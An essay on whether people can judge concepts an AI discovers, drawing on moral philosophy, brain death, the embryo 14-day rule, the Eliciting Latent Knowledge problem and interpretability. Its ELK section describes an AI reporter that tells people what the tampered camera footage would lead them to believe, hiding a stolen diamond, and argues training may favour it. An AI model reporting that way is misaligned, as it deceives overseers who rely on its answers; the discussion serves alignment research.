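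*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperative testimony, unlike plain deference, can give the listener moral understanding. A patient who could question the AI, try out reasons and have it correct her might gain some of the abilities on Hills's list. Abilities that involve new cases would be the hardest to acquire, because she can't practise on cases she can't recognise.

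### Extending a judgment to new cases

People may not be able to avoid grasping the concept by writing down a rule for the AI to apply. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no such rule will capture what a decent person knows. Kindness, for example, involves paying attention to other people's feelings. But sometimes an action will upset one person when another has a right to it, and then the right may be what matters. A kind person sees this when it happens. If she tried to write out her moral outlook as a set of rules, McDowell thinks, then however careful she was, following them mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, because the rules had left out part of her outlook and not because she had changed her mind.

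*Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) reconstructs an argument McDowell made in 1981 about what philosophers now call thick concepts, such as "cruel" or "courageous", which seem to describe and evaluate at once. An observer might watch a community use a word for some virtue and want to predict which new actions its members will apply it to. He doesn't have to share their admiration for these actions, but McDowell doubts that he could always succeed without at least trying to make sense of it. The actions may have nothing in common that he could identify from outside, so a list of past examples would give him no pattern to extend.

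R. M. Hare replied that someone who cares nothing for kindness could still learn what other people call kind and predict what they would say about someone new. Blomberg objects that this assumes the examples share some describable feature, which McDowell denies. Simon Blackburn gives a more careful reply, accepting that "funny" has no such feature but arguing that "courageous" and most other moral terms do cover a recognisable range of things. Jonathan Dancy suggested that even a concept with no describable pattern might be learnable, since networks that learn from examples don't need a rule. Blomberg finds McDowell's argument weak against its original target, the view that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. But he thinks Hare has the burden of proof on whether an outsider could learn the concept.

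Dancy's suggestion looks more plausible now that chatbots can tell a kind remark from a patronising one in unscripted conversations. McDowell could answer that chatbots aren't outsiders in his sense, because they learned from a vast amount of insiders' writing and may have picked up the point of the concept along with its uses.

People are outsiders to a concept discovered by AI. Suppose doctors agree that raising the hospital quantity is fine in most adults but would be cruel in certain patients, and the AI asks which ones. McDowell would expect any rule they gave, such as an age limit, to go wrong before long. To answer case by case instead, they have to see what differs between the cases. Bernard Williams, whom Blomberg quotes on this point, thought that an observer has to grasp imaginatively what a concept is for, even if he doesn't share the values behind it. A doctor who has no idea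 why the AI groups these patients together can memorise how it classified the last hundred, but she can't tell where the next one belongs or whether the grouping has anything to do with cruelty.

### Lacking a word for one's own life

A missing concept can cause trouble even for someone who knows the facts better than anyone. Carmita Wood started work at a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. According to Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, a promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who kept touching her. The stress gave her chronic arm pain. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefits and an official asked why she had left, she could only say that her reasons were personal. The state denied her claim and rejected her appeal.

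In 1975 Wood asked a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's women's group for help. Every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about these experiences and needed a name for them to use in the advertisement. Somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

*Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) presents Wood as someone who couldn't make full sense of her own experience. She found it upsetting and demeaning, but was somehow aware that these words didn't capture it. Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice, which happens when people can't understand or communicate something important about their lives because their group has had too little say in making shared concepts. The women in Farley's group made the missing concept by comparing their experiences, and then campaigned for everyone else to adopt it.

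Several critics doubt that Wood was confused at all. They argue that she wouldn't have taken her experience to a feminist group unless she knew roughly what had happened to her. Clanchy finds this persuasive and relies only on the less disputed claim that Wood couldn't get the official to understand.

The critics are probably right that Wood didn't need a new word to know that the professor's behaviour was hateful, since she had tried to transfer and then given up her job over it. But she couldn't easily judge on her own that it was the same kind of wrong as things happening to other women at other workplaces, or that it was a good reason to resign rather than a private misfortune. These judgments are about a category, and people needed to have the category before they could make them.

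The same could be true of something an AI finds. A system analysing staff records might discover an unnamed pattern in how some managers treat their employees, and the pattern might predict illness and resignations. The system's developers might look through years of exit interviews and find no complaints about this treatment, only many employees recorded as leaving for personal reasons. Wood's example also gives some ground for optimism, because the group could form the concept from one another's cases without a theory of harassment.

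### When is a person dead?

Mistakes about moral status are especially serious because they can lead people to disregard someone's interests entirely. Science has already forced people to make new judgments about status, and two of these are well documented. One began with the mechanical ventilator. Until the 1950s, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped too. Ventilators kept such patients breathing, so their hearts could keep beating. In 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients whose hearts were beating although their brains showed no sign of activity, and called the condition *coma dépassé* (a state beyond coma). By the usual test, a beating heart, these patients were alive.

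In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed to count patients in irreversible coma as dead. Its thirteen members included a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* told doctors to look for a patient who doesn't respond to anything, doesn't move, doesn't breathe during three minutes off the ventilator, and has no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out a very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

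To accept this, people had to understand that such patients never recover and that doctors could reliably tell them from patients who might. Of the four grades, the committee offered knowledge of effects and a way of sorting new cases, but almost nothing of the fourth. Its report barely argued that these patients *are* dead. It gave practical reasons for calling them dead: the burden on families and hospitals, and the controversy that the old definition caused when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

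In 1981, a US presidential commission offered an explanation, arguing that the brain is what makes the body work as a single organism. A model law of the same year, which most states adopted in some form, counts a person as dead when all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. The neurologist Alan Shewmon (1998) collected about 175 cases in which the body had survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, in one case for more than 14 years. Bodies that can fight infections and grow seem to be working as organisms. Some patients who are brain-dead by all the standard tests still release hormones from the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, so it is doubtful that the tests match the wording of the law.

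The dispute has affected families. In December 2013 doctors in California declared a girl named Jahi McMath dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows religious objections to brain death, and her body lived until June 2018. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began working on a new definition of death in 2021 but paused in 2023 because its members couldn't agree. Most doctors still use tests descended from Beecher's. They mostly agree about which patients are brain-dead, but much less about why brain death counts as death.

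### When does an embryo count?

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in July 1978. Her birth meant that human embryos could exist in a laboratory, and someone had to decide what scientists could do with them. The British government gave the question to a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984.

The members of the Warnock committee needed to learn some embryology, which the biologist Anne McLaren taught them. About 15 days after fertilisation, a faint line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo. Before then, the embryo can still split into twins, and many of its cells will become the placenta rather than part of a baby. The majority proposed that no one should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990.

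The committee chose not to answer the question of when a person begins. Its report says that the question mixes facts with moral judgments, although it looks purely factual, so the members instead considered how people ought to treat an embryo. The streak gave them a reason to draw the line around the end of the second week, though nobody claimed that an embryo's moral standing changes suddenly at that point. Setting the limit in days also made the rule easy to check. Three of the sixteen members rejected the rule and opposed all research on embryos. They knew as much embryology as the others, so learning more would probably not have changed their minds.

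For thirty years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, since they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped 14 days as an absolute limit from its guidelines in 2021, and in November 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending it to 28. Supporters say that research on the third and fourth weeks, when the organs begin to form, could explain miscarriages and birth defects. Opponents say that a limit does little to restrain research if regulators extend it as soon as it gets in the way.

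The rule is harder to apply to embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells, without sperm or egg. In 2023, a group in Israel made some that closely resembled a human embryo at about 14 days. Counting days worked as long as every embryo developed in the same order from the same starting point, but embryo models have no moment of fertilisation to count from and might skip the early stages. To decide which models the rule should cover, people have to go back to what the day limit stood for, which the Warnock committee had good reasons for not spelling out.

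### Conceptual disruption

Philosophers of technology call this sort of upheaval conceptual disruption. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, distinguish three forms of it. People may have no concept for a new thing (a gap), several concepts that seem to fit but conflict (an overlap), or a concept that still applies but no longer suits the values and purposes it used to serve (a misalignment). A patient on a ventilator with a beating heart and a dead brain is a case of overlap, because the patient is alive by one test and dead by the other. Hopster and Löhr argue that people who revise concepts in response are usually trying to keep those concepts working under new conditions rather than to improve them. This fits the Harvard committee well, since it wanted doctors to be able to go on using the word "dead" to decide when to stop treatment.

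Ventilators and transplants upset old norms before new ones had formed, so people no longer knew what they owed one another. In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) considers whether this uncertainty is always harmful, because it prevents people from knowing their obligations, or whether it can be harmless when it leads to something better or reflects honest deliberation. A doctor treating one of Mollaret and Goulon's patients in 1960 might reasonably have said that the uncertainty was harmful even though it reflected honest deliberation.

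The disruption from ventilators and embryos was obvious, unlike that from most AI-discovered concepts. Relatives could see a warm body breathing with a machine, and newspapers could print pictures of Louise Brown. A new quantity inside a model that recommends treatments disturbs nobody. It may leave exactly the kind of gap that Hopster and Löhr describe without anyone feeling uncertain, in which case no committee will meet to address it.

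### How much understanding each judgment needs

Knowing a thing's effects, the second grade, is enough to judge its instrumental value. It can also be enough for a rough verdict on an unfamiliar experience, as with kidney stones, if people who have had the experience can describe it in familiar words. None of the four grades is enough for a full verdict on such an experience. The philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She could refer to light blue, list its effects, sort samples with an instrument and explain how the eye responds to it, but she wouldn't know what it is like to see light blue until she saw it herself.

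To judge whether something has final value, meaning value for its own sake, a person needs the third grade of grasp, which is being able to sort new cases. If she can't recognise the thing when she meets it, she may be responding to whatever usually comes with it. For example, someone who says she loves opera may only enjoy the interval. An instrument that sorts cases for her isn't enough, because she has to see what about them could be worth caring about. She doesn't need the fourth grade, since people valued friendship for its own sake long before anyone could explain how friendships form.

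Questions of moral status demand the most understanding. With familiar animals the third grade is enough, since people can see that a dog is in pain without knowing any neurology. With an unfamiliar being, appearances are a poor guide, and people have to know which of its features matter before they can sort cases. That requires at least part of the fourth grade, which is enough of an explanation to tell whether the being can suffer or has other interests. Beecher's and Warnock's committees managed with less, but they were drawing lines for human bodies and human embryos, which everyone already knew a good deal about. Even so, their lines caused problems as soon as a case arose that the committees hadn't foreseen.

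## Can a new concept be put into human terms without already knowing human values?

One plan is for AI to answer factual questions in terms people already understand and leave the value judgments to them, much as a court interpreter can translate testimony without having an opinion about the verdict. If the plan works, nobody needs to teach the AI what people care about. The patient asks what would happen if a treatment raised the hospital quantity, gets a true answer in ordinary words, and makes up her own mind. This requires keeping translation separate from values, which is easy for "the diamond is gone" but may be harder for something people have never needed a word for.

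### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the Alignment Research Center, worked out the plan in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond is still there at the end. But some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and people would approve those too. Yet the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it couldn't predict the video correctly.

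Developers could try to solve this problem by adding a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in hard ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator answers by converting the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people are right. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe.

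Training may even favour the simulator. If people mislabel some of the easy cases, the simulator gets a better score because it copies their mistakes. The simulator may also be the simpler program. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while the imaginary people in this world see only rough counts of live cells and think in terms of moving objects. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about how objects behave, which grow more slowly.

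In 2021 Christiano gave roughly even odds that there is a solution that works in the worst case. The problem is still open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which starts from the same distinction between translator and simulator, varies the quality of oversight during training in the hope that the model will later act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty. A method that looks only at behaviour may produce the simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI that training produces will be a simulator.

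The theorem is about honesty and doesn't address translation. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. They add that without this assumption it is hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues limit the plan to what they call narrow elicitation. The AI only has to answer questions that already make sense to the person asking and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. It doesn't have to explain new concepts. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way of asking about.

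Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that knows flu comes from viruses, while its users believe it comes from miasma, a kind of bad air. Suppose ten people fall ill with flu after a party. Ideally, the AI would say that there was miasma at the party, without having to teach anyone about germs, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people use the word for. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say that there was no miasma, even though people would have guessed that there was. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure, because the concept is too vague for questions about it to have clear answers.

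A person who is told that "miasma", or bad air, made her friends ill learns that nobody poisoned them, which is enough to decide against calling the police. She would have more trouble judging whether it is fair to make a guest who feels well stay at home for a week, because the reason is that the guest may be carrying something, and the idea of bad air doesn't include anything a guest could carry.

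Another of their examples concerns things for which people have no concept. Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain tipped the choice. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people never had a better one. Then Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says Paris, but only because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would normally answer. Here the AI must not say that Bob learned the answer at school, because people do have an account of how someone knows a capital city, and in this case that account is false. By this standard, changes in the hospital quantity are like Bob's 7. People have no account of the quantity that could turn out to be false, so the AI may treat the changes as noise.

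Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers may still be enough for safety, because people who stay safe can leave the hard questions to their future selves. In a good future, nobody should have to ask borderline questions about whether people are alive and well. But they concede that judging whether an alien form of life matters morally might take concepts people don't yet have. Narrow elicitation postpones such judgments, but the patient may have to decide about her treatment this week.

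### What the translation throws away

Before the 2021 report, Christiano had written the translation down as a formula. Let *S* be the set of possible histories of the world as a person would describe them, and *S*′ the set of histories as the AI would describe them. A map *c* turns each history in *S*′ into one in *S*. For example, the AI might record what is at every point in space, and *c* would turn this into "the diamond is in the robber's bag". Suppose that the person and the AI have both seen a video ω. The intended answer to a question *q* is:

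Intended(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

Here *O*′(*s*′) is the video that a history *s*′ would produce, and *P*′ stands for the AI's probabilities. So the AI works out which of its histories are likely given the video, translates them with *c*, and reads off the answer. The answer a person would infer from the same video is:

Human(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

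In this formula, the probabilities *P* and the predicted videos *O* are the person's own. If someone has hacked a camera to show a cat in an empty room, and the AI can tell, the first formula gives "no cat" and the second gives "cat". A reporter that uses the second formula doesn't need *c*. Since *c* may be very complicated, this is another way training could produce the simulator.

Even the intended answer leaves things out. In Christiano's example, an AI models bacteria but the person has never heard of them, so *c* translates two histories that differ only in which bacteria live where into the same history. If the person has the concept of illness, she can still learn that Alice is ill, but Alice's illnesses will seem to come and go for no reason. If she lacks that concept too, even Alice's coughing may seem random. Some cases are borderline. Alice might have a few unusual bacteria in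 her lungs that will never make her ill, and it isn't clear whether *c* should translate this as "ill" or "not ill". Christiano thinks it would be better for the AI to mention the complication, even if it couldn't fully explain it.

Let *v*(*s*) be the value that a person gives to a history *s*. An AI that relies on her judgments gives one of its own histories the value *v*(*c*(*s*′)), so any two histories that *c* merges get the same value. The person can still take account of a difference that shows up later, because histories run through time. Bacteria that give Alice pneumonia next month, for example, lead to a different human history, and the person can object to it. This is also why Christiano worries less than he once did about the tiny machines. But if a difference never shows up in human terms, the person can't give it any weight.

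In de Font-Reaulx's formula, *c* preserves the familiar effects but sets the final value, *r*(*o*), to zero for everything it discards, with no sign that it has done so. Nobody objects to this for bacteria, but if the hospital quantity were itself a kind of suffering that patients couldn't report, the patient could ask a perfectly honest AI every question she could think of and never learn about it.

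The AI could avoid this by stretching a human word to cover the quantity, such as by calling it "a sort of pain", but then it has to decide whether the word fits.

### Do people need their values to extend a concept?

Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, claims that an AI can't correctly decide how human concepts apply to strange cases if it has learned only from factual questions. When people meet a strange enough case, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on their values. An AI can learn people's current concepts from answers to questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", but not how people would extend those concepts to cases far from any in the data.

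Miles credits the idea to conversations with Alex Flint and two other researchers. Flint's essay, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, gives an example from a paragliding event. The organisers had legal and practical reasons for sorting pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. All the facts were clear, but the organisers still had to choose a group for the pilot. The pilot belonged with the licensed group if they wanted to keep beginners away from difficult launches, but with the unlicensed group if they were worried about the law.

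The redefinition of death is a more serious example. The Harvard committee knew what ventilators did, and it extended the word "dead" partly because of the burden on families and the need for organs. Even if an AI had learned to use the word perfectly from every death certificate issued before 1950, it would have had little basis for predicting the committee's decision.

But some concepts seem to carry over between agents whatever those agents value. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for recovering one agent's concept from another's don't mention values. In one of their examples, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches almost certainly give the same result, and anyone who knows the bias can say what it was. If it is nearly fair, the batches may well disagree, and the guarantee of recovery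 becomes weak. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have picked out most of the likely meanings before they heard the words.

Flint could accept all this. He agrees that good concepts follow real divisions in nature, but thinks nature has far more divisions than people can track. When an old concept stops working, several new ones may fit the facts equally well, and people choose among them according to their goals. On this view, an AI can learn a lot about where the divisions are without knowing anyone's values, but it needs those values to predict which division people will choose.

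### The oracle argument

Flint tried to turn this view into a proof. He supposed that somebody had solved the translation problem, and looked for an absurd consequence. Take a yes-or-no question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" and the set *C* of all cases in which it has a true answer. People can answer some of these cases perfectly, and can tell which ones they are. Call these the easy set, *E*. An automated ontology identifier is a procedure that takes a predictor and people's answers for *E*, and produces a reporter that meets two requirements:

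- **Conservative.** It never says yes when the truth is no. It may say no when the truth is yes.
- **Helpful.** It says yes in at least one case outside *E*.

Both requirements seem modest. Without the first, the reporter could answer at random, and without the second, it could memorise the easy cases and say no to everything else. The procedure also needs a suitable predictor, meaning one whose internal activity contains some simple signal that meets both requirements. (For example, two particular neurons might be active only when the diamond really is in the vault.)

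Taken together, they have a surprising consequence:

1. People label the first easy set, *E*₀.
2. The procedure produces a reporter that says yes in some case outside *E*₀. Because the reporter is conservative, this answer must be correct.
3. Developers add all such cases to *E*₀. The larger set, *E*₁, is as reliable as the labels people gave.
4. They train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and run the procedure again on *E*₁. Then they repeat the whole process.

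If developers can always find a suitable predictor, they can keep enlarging the set until it includes all of *C*. They then have an oracle that answers every case correctly, even though its only human input was a limited number of easy factual answers.

Flint finds this implausible. In very strange cases, people would have to decide what they wanted "diamond" to mean, and the oracle would have to get that decision right without any information about what people want. He concludes that a procedure with both guarantees probably can't exist.

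The oracle is surprising, but Flint looked for an impossibility theorem and found no formal contradiction. The construction also has a gap, because a set can keep growing forever without covering everything. A commenter on the essay showed this with another of Flint's questions, whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology. Suppose the easy set contains simply worded essays of up to 100,000 characters. Under a trivial new rule, if an essay ends in a blank space, the reporter deletes that space and judges what remains. Each round of the rule lets the reporter handle essays with one more blank at the end, so every round counts as helpful, but even after infinitely many rounds the reporter can't judge a difficult essay. Flint agreed that he might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases in each round.

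### The mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond

In the discussion of his essay, Flint gave an example of a change that matters for one concept and not for another. A surgical robot proposes to turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the atoms. All the dog's organs would work, but it would starve. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the dog's body would have the wrong forms to live on any food on Earth. An owner who didn't know this might ask only whether the dog would be healthy, and even an autopsy would show her nothing wrong.

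If the robot mirrored the diamond instead, nobody would mind, and the diamond would still be in the vault. The AI can't assume that a geometrically simple change is harmless, since mirroring the dog would kill it even though rotating it wouldn't. Flint thinks the AI would need to know what people value about dogs and diamonds.

But the two cases also differ factually, which weakens the example. People expect a healthy dog to eat, run about and live for years, and the mirrored dog won't. They expect a diamond to be hard, sparkle and fetch a high price, and the mirrored diamond will do all of this, because a perfect diamond crystal is identical to its mirror image. An AI could stop applying a word once the predictions people attach to it fail. This rule would separate the dog from the diamond without any information about values.

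The rule has trouble when only some of the predictions hold. Suppose the robot's makers also promise to deliver mirror-image dog food for life. The dog will run about happily for years, but it will die if the deliveries stop. Its owner might well call it healthy. A charity that finds homes for stray dogs might not, because it has to consider what happens if the next family moves abroad. The owner and the charity know the same facts and would agree about every ordinary dog. They disagree about this one because they use the word "healthy" for different purposes, as Miles would predict.

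### Can the AI know when to stop?

Several commenters replied that Flint had switched to cases outside *C*. He defined *C* as the cases in which the question has a clear answer, but then worried about cases in which people would have to decide what the question means. If *C* included those cases, it would be much harder to believe that developers can always find a suitable predictor, and the absurd conclusion would not be surprising.

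Another suggestion was to let the reporter answer "ambiguous". An AI searching for a plan could then choose one that keeps the diamond plainly safe, without ever having to settle whether a diamond that somebody had taken apart and rebuilt was still the same diamond. Alternatively, the enlargement might stop early. For example, it is always safe to add cases that follow logically from the easy ones, and the process could end with a set only somewhat larger than the original.

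Others doubted that any reporter could be perfectly conservative, since no amount of data makes an answer certain. Even if each round has a 99% chance of adding no errors, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Flint answered that developers could train several reporters on different sensors and accept only the cases on which they all agreed. This helps if the reporters make mistakes independently, but cameras and microphones record the same world, so reporters trained on them may make the same mistakes. A reporter whose confidence falls as cases get stranger would avoid the paradox, because it would never treat its own guesses as equal to human labels.

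One commenter proposed a more direct argument. Two situations could have the same answers in all the easy cases but different answers in one hard case. A reporter that sees only the easy cases can't be sure which situation it is in, so it can't safely say yes to the hard one. Flint objected that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning, which does learn to tell cats from dogs. That objection seems to fail because a cat classifier doesn't come with a guarantee. The commenter's argument applies well to the owner and the charity, who give identical answers about ordinary dogs. An AI couldn't learn from any number of those answers whose meaning of "healthy" it should use for the mirrored dog.

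Flint's main reply is that a reporter has to know when to stop or say "ambiguous", and that this takes knowledge of human values too. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so an AI that can recognise when this happens must know a lot about those goals. Developers could forbid it to extend words to mirror-imaged things, but it would eventually meet some other change nobody had anticipated.

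This argument is convincing for a reporter that has to stop at exactly the right point, but a reporter that is allowed to stop too early needs much less information. It can check the predictions that people attach to a word and answer "ambiguous" whenever a few of them fail. It will sometimes ask needless questions, and it may miss a prediction that nobody mentioned because everyone took it for granted, but it doesn't need information about people's preferences. So an AI can probably learn roughly where a human concept stops working without learning human values, though it can't learn from factual answers alone how people would want to extend the concept past that point.

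Most AI-discovered concepts will be past that point from the start. If the patient asks whether the hospital quantity is a kind of pain, a careful reporter may have to say "ambiguous" and describe how the quantity resembles pain and how it differs. The patient, or people like her, must then decide whether the word "pain" should cover it. That decision is a value judgment, and the interpreter can't finish the translation until they make it.

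### Inferring values when concepts differ

An AI could try to fill the gap by learning people's values from their behaviour and using those values to predict how they would extend a concept. But inferring values from behaviour in turn requires knowing which concepts people are using. Rane and colleagues illustrated this problem with their example of Alice and the bakery, analysed it mathematically, and tested it on people.

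The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, watches a person's route and asks which rewards would make that route a sensible one. It assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the world. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption and estimate the rewards and the person's picture together:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

Here ζ is the route, *R* is the set of rewards, and *T̃* is the person's simplified picture of what leads to what. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A combination of rewards and picture becomes more likely if it was plausible beforehand and would have produced the route. For example, someone standing in a bike lane might want a bicycle to hit her, or she might not know what a bike lane is. The second explanation is far more plausible, but the standard method excludes it.

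They also give an upper limit on how much worse an AI could perform if it ignores the difference between the person's picture *T̃* and the true one, *T*:

gap ≤ γ × |*R*|max ÷ (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between *T* and *T̃*)

|*R*|max is the size of the largest reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. If γ is 0.9, the factor γ ÷ (1 − γ)² is 90. If γ is 0.99, it is 9,900. So the same small misunderstanding can do over a hundred times more damage when the distant future counts for more. The formula gives the worst case, and the usual error may be much smaller.

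The experiment used three grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some square blocks that looked like obstacles. A few had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through. The simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either knew about the notches or didn't, which made four scenarios. A hundred people watched replays of the routes and said, for each scenario, whether the walker knew about the notches and whether it preferred pink to yellow.

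In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of people got the preference right. In the hard scenario, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand the notches, and reached the pink goal on only one of three grids. Even then, 70% of people correctly said that the walker preferred pink, as did the joint algorithm. The standard algorithm chose yellow, and 30% of people made the same mistake, taking the walker's ignorance for a preference. Across the scenarios, people's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint algorithm and 0.76 with the standard one. These correlations rest on only four scenarios, so the hard scenario is better evidence than the difference between them.

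The researchers specified in advance that notches were the thing a walker might not understand, which gave the joint algorithm an advantage it would rarely have outside the laboratory. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless features a person might overlook, and that a simple built-in list would not be enough.

An AI that has discovered a concept at least knows one thing that people don't, but patients' behaviour gives it no evidence comparable to the walker's single visit to the pink goal.

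## What can interpretability tell a person who has to judge a concept?

Researchers may be able to tell patients more about the hospital quantity, although an AI can't learn from the patients' behaviour how they would value it. The model that uses the quantity represents it as a pattern of numbers. Researchers can check which patients' records produce the pattern, and how the model's predictions change when they alter the pattern. They can do both without asking the AI anything, so they don't have to trust its answers. But they first have to find the pattern, without a name or a set of examples to search with.

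### Finding a concept that has no name

Researchers can fairly easily find a concept that people already have. To find "pneumonia", they can compare the model's activity on records of patients with and without it. The difference gives them a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for one concept. They can't do this for the hospital quantity, because nobody can say which patients have a lot of it.

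They could instead examine the model's neurons one by one. A neuron is a unit that produces a single number, its activation, for each input. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs.

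A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract interpretable features from a small language model. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied the method to ESM-2, a model that learned to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. They ran five million proteins through a small version of ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons. In each layer, every amino acid produces a list *x* of 320 numbers. The autoencoder converts *x* into 10,240 new numbers, one for each feature, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

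*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is that feature's concept vector, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt list and the total activation of the features. The second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time, so only a few are used to describe each amino acid. This favors features that each capture a common pattern. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, by looking at the proteins that activate it most.

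### What the protein features matched

Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have marked parts of proteins such as binding sites and structural motifs. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, and these covered only 15 concepts. Simon and Zou also scrambled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the scrambled model. The resulting features often matched particular amino acids but never the more complex biological concepts, so the original matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

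A feature can match a label that doesn't describe exactly what it responds to, so someone who judged the feature by that label would be judging the wrong thing. One feature responds to just two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never responds outside the region, but it covers only 1.1% of the region's amino acids, so it would score about 0.02 out of 1 on the usual measure, which combines accuracy and coverage. Simon and Zou therefore gave a feature credit for a whole region if it responded anywhere inside it, which raised this feature's score to 1. This is a sensible way to find related concepts, but the label describes the region, not the two positions. In another case, three features shared the label of one kind of barrel-shaped protein, although two of them also responded to other barrels.

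The Swiss-Prot labels covered less than 20% of the features. The rest may still match concepts biologists already have. One feature responded strongly to a protein with a motif called a Nudix box, which was missing from the protein's Swiss-Prot labels but confirmed by another database. Another feature responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists know but Swiss-Prot doesn't label. Simon and Zou think some of the remaining features could represent new motifs, though their worked examples all involve things biologists already knew about.

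They then asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe 1,200 of the features. For each feature, Claude saw up to 40 proteins, ranging from ones that activated it strongly to ones that didn't activate it at all. Claude then used its description to predict the feature's activation on other proteins. The median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72, and features without a good Swiss-Prot match did almost as well as the others. So the lack of a match is weak evidence that a feature can't be described. But a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52), and a judge can't tell from the correlation whether the other half is noise or a part of the concept that existing words don't capture.

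Researchers have started to examine genome models too. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on the Arc Institute's DNA models.

Sparse autoencoders have disappointed many of the people who use them on language models. *Methodological disaster zone* reports that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for steering language models. According to *God Help Us*, a feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text that was vaguely awe-inspiring or had no logical connection to God, and different teams that mapped the same model got different features. If one team's map contains the hospital quantity and another's splits it into three features, the patient needs to know which of these she is supposed to judge.

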